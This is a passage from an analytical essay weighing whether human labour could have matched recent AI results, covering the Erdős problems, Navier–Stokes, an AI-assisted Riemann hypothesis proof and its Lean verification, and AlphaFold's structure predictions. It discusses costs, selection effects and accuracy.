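The research group Epoch AI came closer to the comparison Hoel wanted, at least between models. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from the 652 unsolved problems on his website as the most interesting and apparently difficult. Each solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if it came from a person. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to deliver a proof or disproof in Lean.

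A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

The difference between Astra and the other models is probably real on this budget, although two successes against none could easily be luck. Epoch AI ran further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved the same two conjectures every time, in six attempts out of six and four out of four, and never needed more than $271. If the other models had even a 50% chance of solving each conjecture per attempt, all eight of their attempts would have failed only once in 256 such tests. Part of the difference may be in the ability to write Lean, which can be much harder than finding the argument. The unit distance disproof, for example, took up 18 pages as ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's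 *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

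Astra first disproved problem 1 in the official run, but Epoch AI had charged that run at another model's lower prices. At Astra's real prices the solution cost $405, so it did not count towards the score.

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, was probably his oldest open problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Before Astra, the best construction had a largest member of about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like, provided n is large enough.

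Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It asks whether a network can need infinitely many colours even though every finite part of it could be coloured with two after losing only a few lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such networks exist however slowly the number of lost lines grows with the size of the part. Astra proved that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours are always sufficient for the whole network.

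The argument for problem 74 is elementary, and Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six solutions to it include three different arguments. A problem with three elementary solutions is unlikely to have been beyond human ability. It seems to have stayed open partly because people expected the opposite answer, as with the unit distance conjecture. That does not explain why the three conjectures in the table that Astra proved true had stayed open. One of them, problem 548, is the well-known Erdős–Sós conjecture, which states that a network with enough lines must contain every tree of a certain size.

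Astra's failures are weak evidence about the remaining problems. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of them, about three each. A model with a 63% chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, less than two months after the test's announcement.

### What a solution costs, and what selection hides

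The two official successes cost $218 and $247, but those figures exclude the 66 failed attempts. At $300 an attempt, the test cost about $10,000 per solution. With the extra attempts included, the five solutions cost about $44,000 each.

Suppose a mathematician costs an employer $200,000 a year, or $100 an hour. Then $10,000 pays for 100 hours of work and $44,000 pays for about 11 weeks. Few mathematicians would expect to solve a problem from Bloom's list in 11 weeks, let alone five in little more than a year. If ten people had each spent three months on one of these problems without solving it, their work would have cost $500,000. AI is now a much cheaper way to solve problems like these, though the figures leave out the cost of training the model. But this doesn't show that more human work would have failed.

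Published successes are hard to interpret when failures go unreported. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of solving each of the 652 open problems on Bloom's website. One attempt at each would produce six or seven solutions on average, and a company that announced only those would make the model look far more reliable than it is. OpenAI found the unit distance disproof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but it did not say how many others the model had failed to solve. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the ten August results would cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 per result. But Brown acknowledged that Astra had also tried other major problems without success.

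Google DeepMind did publish its success rate. In May, it announced that an agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem attempted. At $300 per problem, each solution would have cost about $12,000, close to Epoch AI's figure for harder problems. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the nine solutions came from seven problems, because some had several parts or versions, and that only four of the seven were clearly resolved.

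When AI is tried on hundreds of problems, it will mostly solve the ones that people neglected or misjudged, which are also the ones people could most easily have solved. Daniel Litt, another contributor to Alon and colleagues' paper, contrasts this approach with that of mathematicians, who choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. Bloom tried to reduce this selection effect by choosing conjectures that had already received plenty of human attention. Astra's success on some of those is therefore better evidence of unusual ability than the many solutions to obscure Erdős problems.

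### Navier–Stokes

In September, people and AI systems were both working on closely related problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

The institute's official description allows four solutions, labelled A to D. For A or B, the solver must prove that the flow always stays smooth when nothing pushes the fluid from outside. For C or D, the solver must find a flow that breaks down, and may apply a smooth outside force to it. (The two versions in each pair differ only in whether the fluid fills all of space or repeats like a wallpaper pattern.)

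On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved C and D, as Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains. Scientific American points out that this solves the problem as written, but that many experts think of the problem as a question about fluids with no outside force. The method depends so heavily on the force that it may not extend to that case.

The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had announced solutions to three related problems, including blow-up with an outside force for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. According to Quanta Magazine, they had help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. Both groups relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that departed radically from the methods most others were using. In Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this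 famous math problem*, Buckmaster says that "almost nobody" was working on this approach, and that a mathematician and a language model can now do all this work in a month.

OpenAI's effort was not fully independent. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the rumour was that two of the institute's prize problems had been solved. OpenAI's agents therefore started with a version of the hint that Ma gave ChatGPT. Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck would not say whether the model had been trained on users' data, which might have included the pair's own prompts.

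Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that about 100 OpenAI agents began with the Euler equations and found a blow-up after roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then turned to Navier–Stokes, with roughly 10,000 agents in all, and had a proof 88 hours after the start. The company said a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort. At $200,000 a year, that would pay for 75 person-years of a mathematician's work.

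The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. A person who thought in words at 150 a minute would need about 5,400 person-years to match that. This is more than five times the rough estimate for the classification of finite simple groups, but we can probably infer little from it about how much work people would have needed. Agents write out many thoughts that an expert would skip, and Buckmaster and Alpöge worked through much of the same mathematics in about a month. OpenAI's agents also used 170 billion tokens on other problems during the same effort, so the full total was probably more than twice as large.

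People had supplied the strategy for the Navier–Stokes proof, and two of them, with AI's help, were close behind OpenAI. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of a new capability than its fame suggests. It is harder to say whether Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa or others would soon have reached it without any AI, because so few people had taken up their approach.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of results from the same unreleased model. It contained 722 manuscripts, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A Hindustan Times article the next day reported more than 300 findings, while Epoch AI refers to more than 700 proofs. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

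Epoch AI now lists 17 problems as solved and says the release solved many of them. Those are the most informative part of the release, because Bloom had chosen them before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. The other results in the release are harder to judge without knowing how many problems the model tried and how much computing it used.

A Lean proof can show that a result is correct, but mathematicians have to read the argument to judge how many hints an expert would have needed to find it. Adamczewski and Bloom called their summaries of Astra's five solutions placeholders until experts could write proper papers. They also warned that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method, and that specialists can take a long time to tell such a change from an important new idea. With hundreds of manuscripts arriving in one day, mathematicians may not have time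 to assess most of them.

### How mathematicians' views changed

Alberto recalls Litt saying in January 2026 that AI was, overall, at about the level of a contest problem. By May, Litt was calling the disproof of the unit distance conjecture the first result an AI system had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself. He compared it with a few other well-known problems that turned out to have short, clever solutions, and he expected to hear of quite a few more. He suggested that such problems may stay open because researchers become attached to the wrong approach, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. Either explanation would mean that people could have solved them, and Litt thinks this should make mathematicians uncomfortable about how specialised they have become.

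Gowers misheard the news in May and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggested that AI might have an advantage only on certain kinds of problem, but he did not expect that limit to last, and predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

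The Decoder reports that by late summer Gowers had seen GPT-5.6 Pro solve two problems he had spent considerable time on, each at the first attempt. By then he was worried that mathematicians might stop developing deep expertise, leaving a huge literature that no human community truly understands.

Tao has been more cautious about what the successes prove. In October 2025 he described using ChatGPT to save several hours of calculation. In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he said that most of the evidence for AI's abilities had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". That same month, Alpöge announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Tao studied the counterexample at length and thought it highly unlikely that the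 model had found it by brute force. If he is right, a large team working through the possibilities would probably not have found it either without some insight into where to look.

Saha judged in the summer that, in his own area, the best models were at least as good as a "solid and indefatigable PhD student". This comparison describes labour on a larger scale. It was probably fair for everyday research, but it soon looked too modest for the best results. The Decoder reported in the same article that the institute's remaining prize problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within weeks.

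## Is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis something people could have found?

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is the most famous of the Clay institute's prize problems. On 20 November 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi points out that the selection of easy problems may explain some of AI's successes with Erdős problems but does not explain this proof, because people had named the hypothesis years in advance as a marker of AI progress.

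### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 seem to turn up at random, but mathematicians can estimate how many there are below any given number. For one million, the usual estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for one million is 1,000. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of other results by assuming the hypothesis is true, as the mathematician Kit Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

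Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and Leonhard Euler found that multiplying together one simple factor for each prime gives the same value. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an illustrated guide that Dunn had Claude Fable 5.2 write, uses this equality to show why the zeta function contains information about primes.

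Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and can be plotted as points in a plane. The function equals zero at infinitely many of these points. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros, except one well-understood group, lie on the *critical line*, where the real part is exactly 1/2. Each zero adds a wave to the error in the count of primes, and the wave grows faster the further right the zero lies. A zero with real part 0.7 would sometimes push the error in the count of primes below x to around x^0.7, which is about 16,000 when x is one million.

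The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that hold information about narrower groups of primes, such as those ending in 7. Alpöge and Claude proved that as well.

Earlier progress had been slow. By 1989 mathematicians had proved that at least 40% of the zeros lie on the critical line, and by 2020 they had raised the figure to just under 42%. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ralph Furman published a claimed proof that more than 67.25% do. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude found the argument.

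### A ceiling made from divisibility

Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers. They can translate many, but not all, ideas between the two settings. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Hector Pasten told Scientific American that a proof people understood would complete this kind of dictionary between branches of mathematics.

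In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove the statement in the simpler setting, where the task comes down to showing that an equation does not have too many solutions. He built a polynomial that equals zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 2)^5 equals zero five times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution accounts for 20 of them, there can be at most 50 solutions.

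Mathematicians call these repeats *multiplicity* and use calculus to detect them, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since explained the core of their argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* highlights one central idea from his account, constructing objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size.

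Divisibility can limit the number of primes up to a given point. For example, a nonzero whole number divisible by 2^10, 3^6 and 5^4 must be at least 2^10 × 3^6 × 5^4, or about 467 million. Suppose someone can show that a nonzero whole number is divisible by a known power of every prime up to some point, and can separately work out the number's size. That size gives an upper bound on a weighted count of those primes, because too many primes would make the number larger than it is. It doesn't give a lower bound, because the number may have other factors.

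The objects in the proof come from elliptic curves, which are the curves of certain cubic equations, and from theta functions, which are highly symmetric infinite sums. To get a low enough ceiling, the proof uses a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another in a different setting. Each lift serves the same purpose as extra multiplicity in Stepanov's polynomial. The chain has about √X lifts for primes up to X, or about 1,000 for primes up to one million.

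An online guide to the Lean code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and three stages. The first stage puts an upper bound on a weighted sum over the primes. Each number n up to a limit y that is a prime p or a power of p contributes log p × (y/n − 1), and mathematicians then subtract the expected total. For y = 10, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute 9.11, the expected total is 7.25, and the result is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the result always stays within about 0.046 × √y of 1.84.

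The first stage proves the weaker result that certain combinations of such sums rise no higher than roughly √y throughout some very long stretches. Each stretch runs from a number Y to Y^1.5 (from 10,000 to one million, for instance), and such stretches occur however far out one looks.

The second stage uses that ceiling to show that there are no zeros to the right of the critical line. Such a zero would add a wave that eventually rises far above √y, which would break the ceiling. No floor is needed, because waves rise as well as fall. The third stage uses the zeta function's mirror symmetry about the critical line to show that there are no zeros to the left either. These two stages use well-understood mathematics, so nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

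### Six weeks in October and November

Alpöge's own account, which includes a timeline that Claude compiled, is the main evidence for who did what. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the timeline's last two steps as a breakthrough on 15 November and the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | An argument from OpenAI, in which Alpöge recognises Stepanov's method without the multiplicity |
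| 9 October | A divisibility result for elliptic curves with an extra symmetry |
| 19 October | A short new argument for the simpler, finite setting |
| 20 October | The choice of weighted sum over the primes |
| 15 November | The combination of several techniques that leads to the proof |
| 16 November | The generalised Riemann hypothesis |

The work took 41 days, and its starting point came from another company's AI system. Alpöge writes that he set out to combine two ideas from the finite setting and led Claude to the matching situation for whole numbers. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". For example, Claude suggested √X as the length of the chain of theta lifts, though Alpöge adds that it is hard to see what else the length could have been. He counts "tens" of such moments, according to thezvi's copy of the note.

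Alpöge also says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics, especially the more complicated automorphic forms (the highly symmetric functions on which theta lifts operate). According to Hindustan Times, he warned that his account of Claude's parts comes from a machine-written summary and might make no sense. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) nevertheless concludes from the note that Claude had an important mathematical role and was not just an editing assistant.

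Alpöge is not a neutral witness. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic was about to make its stock market debut when he asked its chief executive whether he could announce the result. He denies any cynical motive for the timing. The announcement omitted which version of Claude he had used, as IBTimes Australia noted, so nobody outside the company can easily repeat the work.

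Mathematicians quickly understood the argument for the finite setting. Alpöge gave it in a footnote, and Zhang (2026), in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II*, wrote it up as a full proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne, without claiming originality. The theorem already had three proofs, which were Deligne's own from 1980, one by Gérard Laumon, and Nicholas Katz's variation on Laumon's. Experts therefore had more than 40 years to find an elementary proof that they could reconstruct from a footnote in days. Alpöge writes that, until he had this argument, he was not convinced the hypothesis would be proved.

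### What the checkers confirmed

Mathematicians normally need months to check a proof of this importance, but this time they needed about a day. On 21 November, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which lists four tests:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
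- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, which the community had isolated in a separate file.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof.

Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. This answers the worry that Claude might have exploited a flaw in Lean's logic.

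Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files, which contain 17,374,215 lines. HeadTopics reports that con-leche then accepted the proof in just over three minutes and a third checker, nanoda, in about 28 minutes. Five files hit the limit on calculation steps in a fourth checker, lean4lean, but passed when he raised it. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

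Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one computer program to check another's work is not circular, because a proof checker is a very different kind of program from a language model. A language model works by statistics, while a checker applies fixed rules literally. A bug in one version of the checker is also unlikely to appear in versions that other people have written in other languages.

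*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) explains that the proof applies to the zeta function and all the Dirichlet L-functions, but not automatically to wider families of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures. According to IBTimes Australia, the Clay institute will consider awarding its $1 million prize only after the solution has appeared in a suitable publication and won general acceptance, and at least two years have passed.

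### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The length of the proof's first version attracted almost as much attention as the theorem. In his note, Alpöge claimed that a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said on 23 November that this was a joke, and he acknowledged that the code contains a lot of unnecessary material.

Two days later Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two much shorter versions with colleagues and Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read. The other has about 76,000, or one line for every 229 in the original, and proves the same theorems. Rubinstein finished checking it on 26 November and found no errors.

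A team outside Anthropic had already examined why the code was so long. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, and much of it is established theory that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A mathematician writing an ordinary paper would cite such theory in a line or two.

Even so, deleting unused code could shorten the proof by at most about 8%, and the team's trimmed version never compiled. Sernau replaced definitions with what they stood for until he had one long, flat proof, simplified it across the boundaries between files, and then repackaged it. Some parts needed completely new arguments, including one that removed the need for all the material related to a difficult conjecture of Vandiver's. Claude wrote all the code, and people mainly directed it.

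An outside programmer using the name jychang was attempting the same thing with far fewer resources, a $100 ChatGPT subscription and a single agent running GPT-6.2 Sol. jychang claimed to have finished about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines when Sernau's version appeared.

People could in principle have read even the first version. At one minute a line, its 17.4 million lines would take about 145 person-years, and Anthropic could have hired enough people to do that in a year. The compact version would take one person about seven and a half months. The length of the first version is a poor measure of how far the proof lies beyond people, because the proof became 229 times shorter in five days without any change in how hard it had been to discover.

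The short version is no better evidence that people could have found the proof, because looking for a shorter proof is far easier once someone has found a first one.

### Why people cannot yet follow all of it

Mathematicians still lack a complete account of the proof that they can read and check. When Sernau released his versions, no mathematician had read the whole proof, and no paper accompanied it. Rubinstein, with help from Claude and two other AI systems, has produced a 265-page draft dated 22 November. Techno-Science describes the draft as incomplete because several intermediate results still lack proofs that researchers can readily understand.

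By 30 November, one project had published a longer exposition of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had prepared another of 1,155. AI did much of the work on both, and Root.cz reports that nobody had yet independently reviewed either in full. In a note of 2 December, the mathematician Olga Holtz still leaves one arithmetic bound without a derivation.

Readers have the most trouble with the proof of the ceiling, which is the most important part. The guide to the Lean code reports separate checks of the step from the ceiling to the hypothesis, but those checks assume the ceiling. The proof of the ceiling passed the checks on the whole code, but the people who compiled the guide had checked only some parts of that proof individually.

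Others have already tried to extend the method. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced a version for another important family, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields. Its code assumes three results without proof. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles, but someone still has to verify that the assumptions match the published theorems they are meant to represent.

Gowers's measure requires counting the hints an expert would have needed to find the proof, which people can't do until they understand it. Rubinstein's 15 steps are only a first attempt at listing those hints. An expert might already know several of the steps, and any one of the others might involve many difficult choices.

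### A draft written without AI

The closest human comparison is a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted it on his blog a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Masullo had been working on the generalised Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years, since the first year of his doctorate at Stanford, and Vakil stressed that Masullo had done so without AI.

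Masullo's aim is broader than Alpöge's, because he wants to cover the Hecke L-functions, which include all the Dirichlet ones. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, he presents a formula that connects the positions of the zeros with arithmetical data, and he intends to deduce from it where the zeros can lie. He sketches the deduction in his introduction, but on page 522 he left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

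Masullo had not meant to release the draft in this state. Brian Conrad, his former supervisor, had been reading it for months, and they expected to spend another year on it before showing it to more specialists. Conrad told The Washington Post that the news about Claude had left them with a difficult choice. Masullo would normally have had time to correct mistakes first, but they feared that if they kept quiet, people would come to believe that human creativity needs AI.

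About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems with the argument, which they had noticed with the help of AI models. He did not describe the problems and declined to judge whether the strategy was correct. thezvi writes that Masullo himself considers the manuscript far from ready.

If Masullo's strategy works, one person came within about a year of a proof after 12 years of work. On the budget reading, 15 or 20 person-years would then have been more than enough. The historical reading would also be true, since he would have finished in late 2027.

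But the draft does not yet contain the main theorems that a proof of the hypothesis needs. Experienced mathematicians have announced proofs before, including Louis de Branges in 2004 and Michael Atiyah in 2018, and experts accepted neither. The draft is therefore only weak evidence that people were close. If its strategy fails, we will learn little about what a larger team could have done, because the draft is mostly the work of one man. Anyone who repairs it now can read Claude's proof and ask an AI model to check the repair, so even a successful repair would not clearly show that people could have found a proof without AI.

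### How much human effort might have been enough?

People had put less direct effort into the Riemann hypothesis than its 167 years as an open problem might suggest. IBTimes Australia reports that many experts spent little time on it because they saw no clear path to a solution. Those who did work on it usually took other approaches. Alain Connes, a Fields Medal winner, described one in February in his survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Using only the primes below 13, he approximated the first 50 zeros, the best of them to more than 50 decimal places, and proved that his approximations lie exactly on the critical line. To prove the hypothesis this way, he would have to show that the approximations converge to the true zeros as he includes more primes.

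In a March interview with Patel, quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Claude's proof seems to be the second, since it links the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised people. It also draws on several other specialised parts of number theory. Each has human experts, so a team of perhaps ten people could have covered them all. But before October nobody had a good reason to assemble that particular team, and the same was true of the unit distance conjecture.

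Writing the proof down would not have been the main obstacle. Masullo produced about 78 pages a year. At that pace, one person would need about 15 years to write an account as long as Naskręcki's, and ten people could share the work.

The effort needed to find the right steps is much harder to estimate. Suppose Claude made 30 surprising choices, and a good team could have listed eight plausible options for each. That gives 8^30, or about 10^27, combinations, too many for any workforce to try. But if the team could tell at every step which option was right, it would need at most 240 attempts, or 20 person-years if each attempt took one person a month.

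The true figure probably lies between these two. People could check some of the intermediate results separately, such as the new argument for the finite setting, and know that they were making progress. They would have found it harder to judge a partly built chain of theta lifts, because the ceiling on the primes comes from a chain of the right length. Both figures also assume that the right option was on the team's list. That assumption is reasonable for the length of the chain, since √X is one of the first formulas anybody would try. It is much less certain for the idea of chaining theta lifts at all. Alpöge says this idea grew out of the finite setting but does not make clear how much of it was his.

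There is more evidence on the historical reading, and most of it is negative. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. They allowed for help from AI, so they presumably thought people alone would take longer. Masullo's draft is the only serious reason to doubt them.

### Has AI overtaken mathematicians?

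The number theorist Ana Caraiani regards the proof as a victory for human mathematics, and much of the record supports her. People invented Stepanov's method, theta lifts and the theory of elliptic curves, and volunteers built much of the library used in the Lean proof. A person also chose the problem and the setting, after preparing for it since he was a student. But this shows only that people supplied the ingredients, and Alpöge credits Claude with many of the choices he found hardest to foresee.

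Yates thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI "had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He discussed the proof on the BBC programme *Inside Science* as a possible "Move 37" for mathematics. The comparison slightly overstates Claude's independence, because AlphaGo chose Move 37 without human guidance during the game, while Alpöge worked with Claude for six weeks.

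Yates is probably right that no mathematician working alone today could have kept up with Claude on this problem, since Alpöge is an expert and says that he could not. But a system can overtake every individual mathematician just by working faster and knowing more fields, and a large enough team might still match it eventually. Once somebody has written an account of the proof that lets specialists count the new ideas, they can begin to judge whether a few dozen number theorists with Alpöge's starting point would have thought of the chain of theta lifts in 20 years.

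## Could more laboratory work have replaced AI prediction and design in biomedicine?

Unlike mathematicians, biologists can make a molecule and measure it to learn a protein's shape or a drug's effect, without predicting anything first. Laboratory work can therefore often replace an AI prediction, and the main question is how much of it people would need to do. For protein structures, the popular estimate is a billion years of work.

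### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living things use 20 main kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids (the *sequence*) cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is slow. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that biologists knew billions of sequences but had determined the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins, each of which took months to years of work.

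AlphaFold's main inputs are a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins, many of them from other species. It can also use the known structures of a few relatives. It predicts a position for every atom except hydrogen and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across the related sequences are probably close together. AlphaFold keeps one table for the related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain, and passes information between them through 48 blocks. It adjusts each pair's entry using the pairs that link both positions to a third, because if A is near B and B is near C, A cannot be far from C. A further stage converts the tables into three-dimensional coordinates, and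 the system runs its output through the whole network again to refine it.

AlphaFold's developers trained it to do this using structures that laboratories had released by April 2018 in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. They had it predict known structures and adjusted its parameters to reduce the errors, over about ten million training examples. They also had a trained version predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins, and used its most confident predictions as extra training data. Training took about 11 days. The finished system can predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor.

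Those 11 days came after much human work. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) stresses that AlphaFold built on decades of experiments to determine protein structures and on statistical methods that other researchers had developed gradually.

### A billion years of doctoral work?

Google DeepMind (2022) released AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that biologists had catalogued. DeepMind claims that AlphaFold may have saved up to one billion years of research. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the University of Cambridge that it was like "a billion years of PhD time done in one year".

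According to VentureBeat, DeepMind reasoned that determining one structure can take a whole PhD and costs $100,000 on average. At five years each, 200 million proteins would take a billion years. But if the average cost is $100,000, five years is a slow case rather than the average. That amount pays for six months of work at $200,000 a year for a scientist and their equipment, and only two years even at $50,000 a year. Google DeepMind (2025) has since used the lower figure of "hundreds of millions of years".

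The estimate also counts every prediction as if it were a finished structure. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) report in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* that AlphaFold has very high confidence, a score above 90, in only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins, and that 42% score below 70. In the bacterium *E. coli*, 73% score above 90. Some low scores are not failures, because parts of many proteins have no fixed shape for an experiment to find.

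A larger correction is that laboratories would not need to measure all 200 million proteins, because many are close relatives with nearly the same shape. In 2023 Inigo Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues grouped the database by shape and found about 2.3 million clusters with more than one member. Measuring one protein from each cluster would give a rough guide to the others in it.

| What people would have to measure | Time for each | Person-years |
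|---|---|---|
| All 200 million proteins | 5 years | 1 billion |
| All 200 million proteins | 6 months | 100 million |
| 36% of them, the very-high-confidence share in human proteins | 6 months | 36 million |
| One protein from each of 2.3 million clusters | 6 months | 1.15 million |

With 100,000 people, the smallest of these projects would take about 12 years and the largest 10,000. Even the smallest would take more than 1,000 times as much labor as the rough estimate for the classification of finite simple groups. It would cost $230 billion at $200,000 a person-year. Governments could in principle pay that, but nothing suggests they would have. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that after decades of work, experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. On the historical reading,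 researchers would not have had anything like this database for a very long time.

### What the predictions get wrong

Measured structures are also more accurate, on average, than predicted ones. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions for 102 proteins with electron density maps, which come from X-ray experiments and show where the atoms in a crystal are. They made the maps without using the published structures of these proteins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the published structures scored an average of 0.86 and the predictions 0.56.

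Some disagreement is normal, because proteins are flexible and a crystal can bend them. The researchers therefore also compared 926 pairs of published structures in which the same protein had crystallised in two different ways. They measured distances in ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

| | Prediction compared with published structure | Two published structures of the same protein |
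|---|---|---|
| Median difference along the backbone | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Side chains in a different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly conflict with the experimental data | 7% | 2% |

Side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone, often determine which other molecules a protein can bind. The scientists who published the structures discussed 733 amino acids by name, and AlphaFold got the side chains of 7% of these clearly wrong too, so it was no more reliable on the details that biologists cared about most.

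AlphaFold's confidence scores help readers find only some of the errors. Even where the score was above 90, about 10% of amino acids were more than 2 Å out of place, compared with 5% in the pairs of measured structures. AlphaFold also leaves out drugs and other small molecules attached to the protein, chemical changes to the chain, and the surrounding conditions. Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool of DeepMind told VentureBeat that it mainly predicts static structures, although many proteins work by changing shape.

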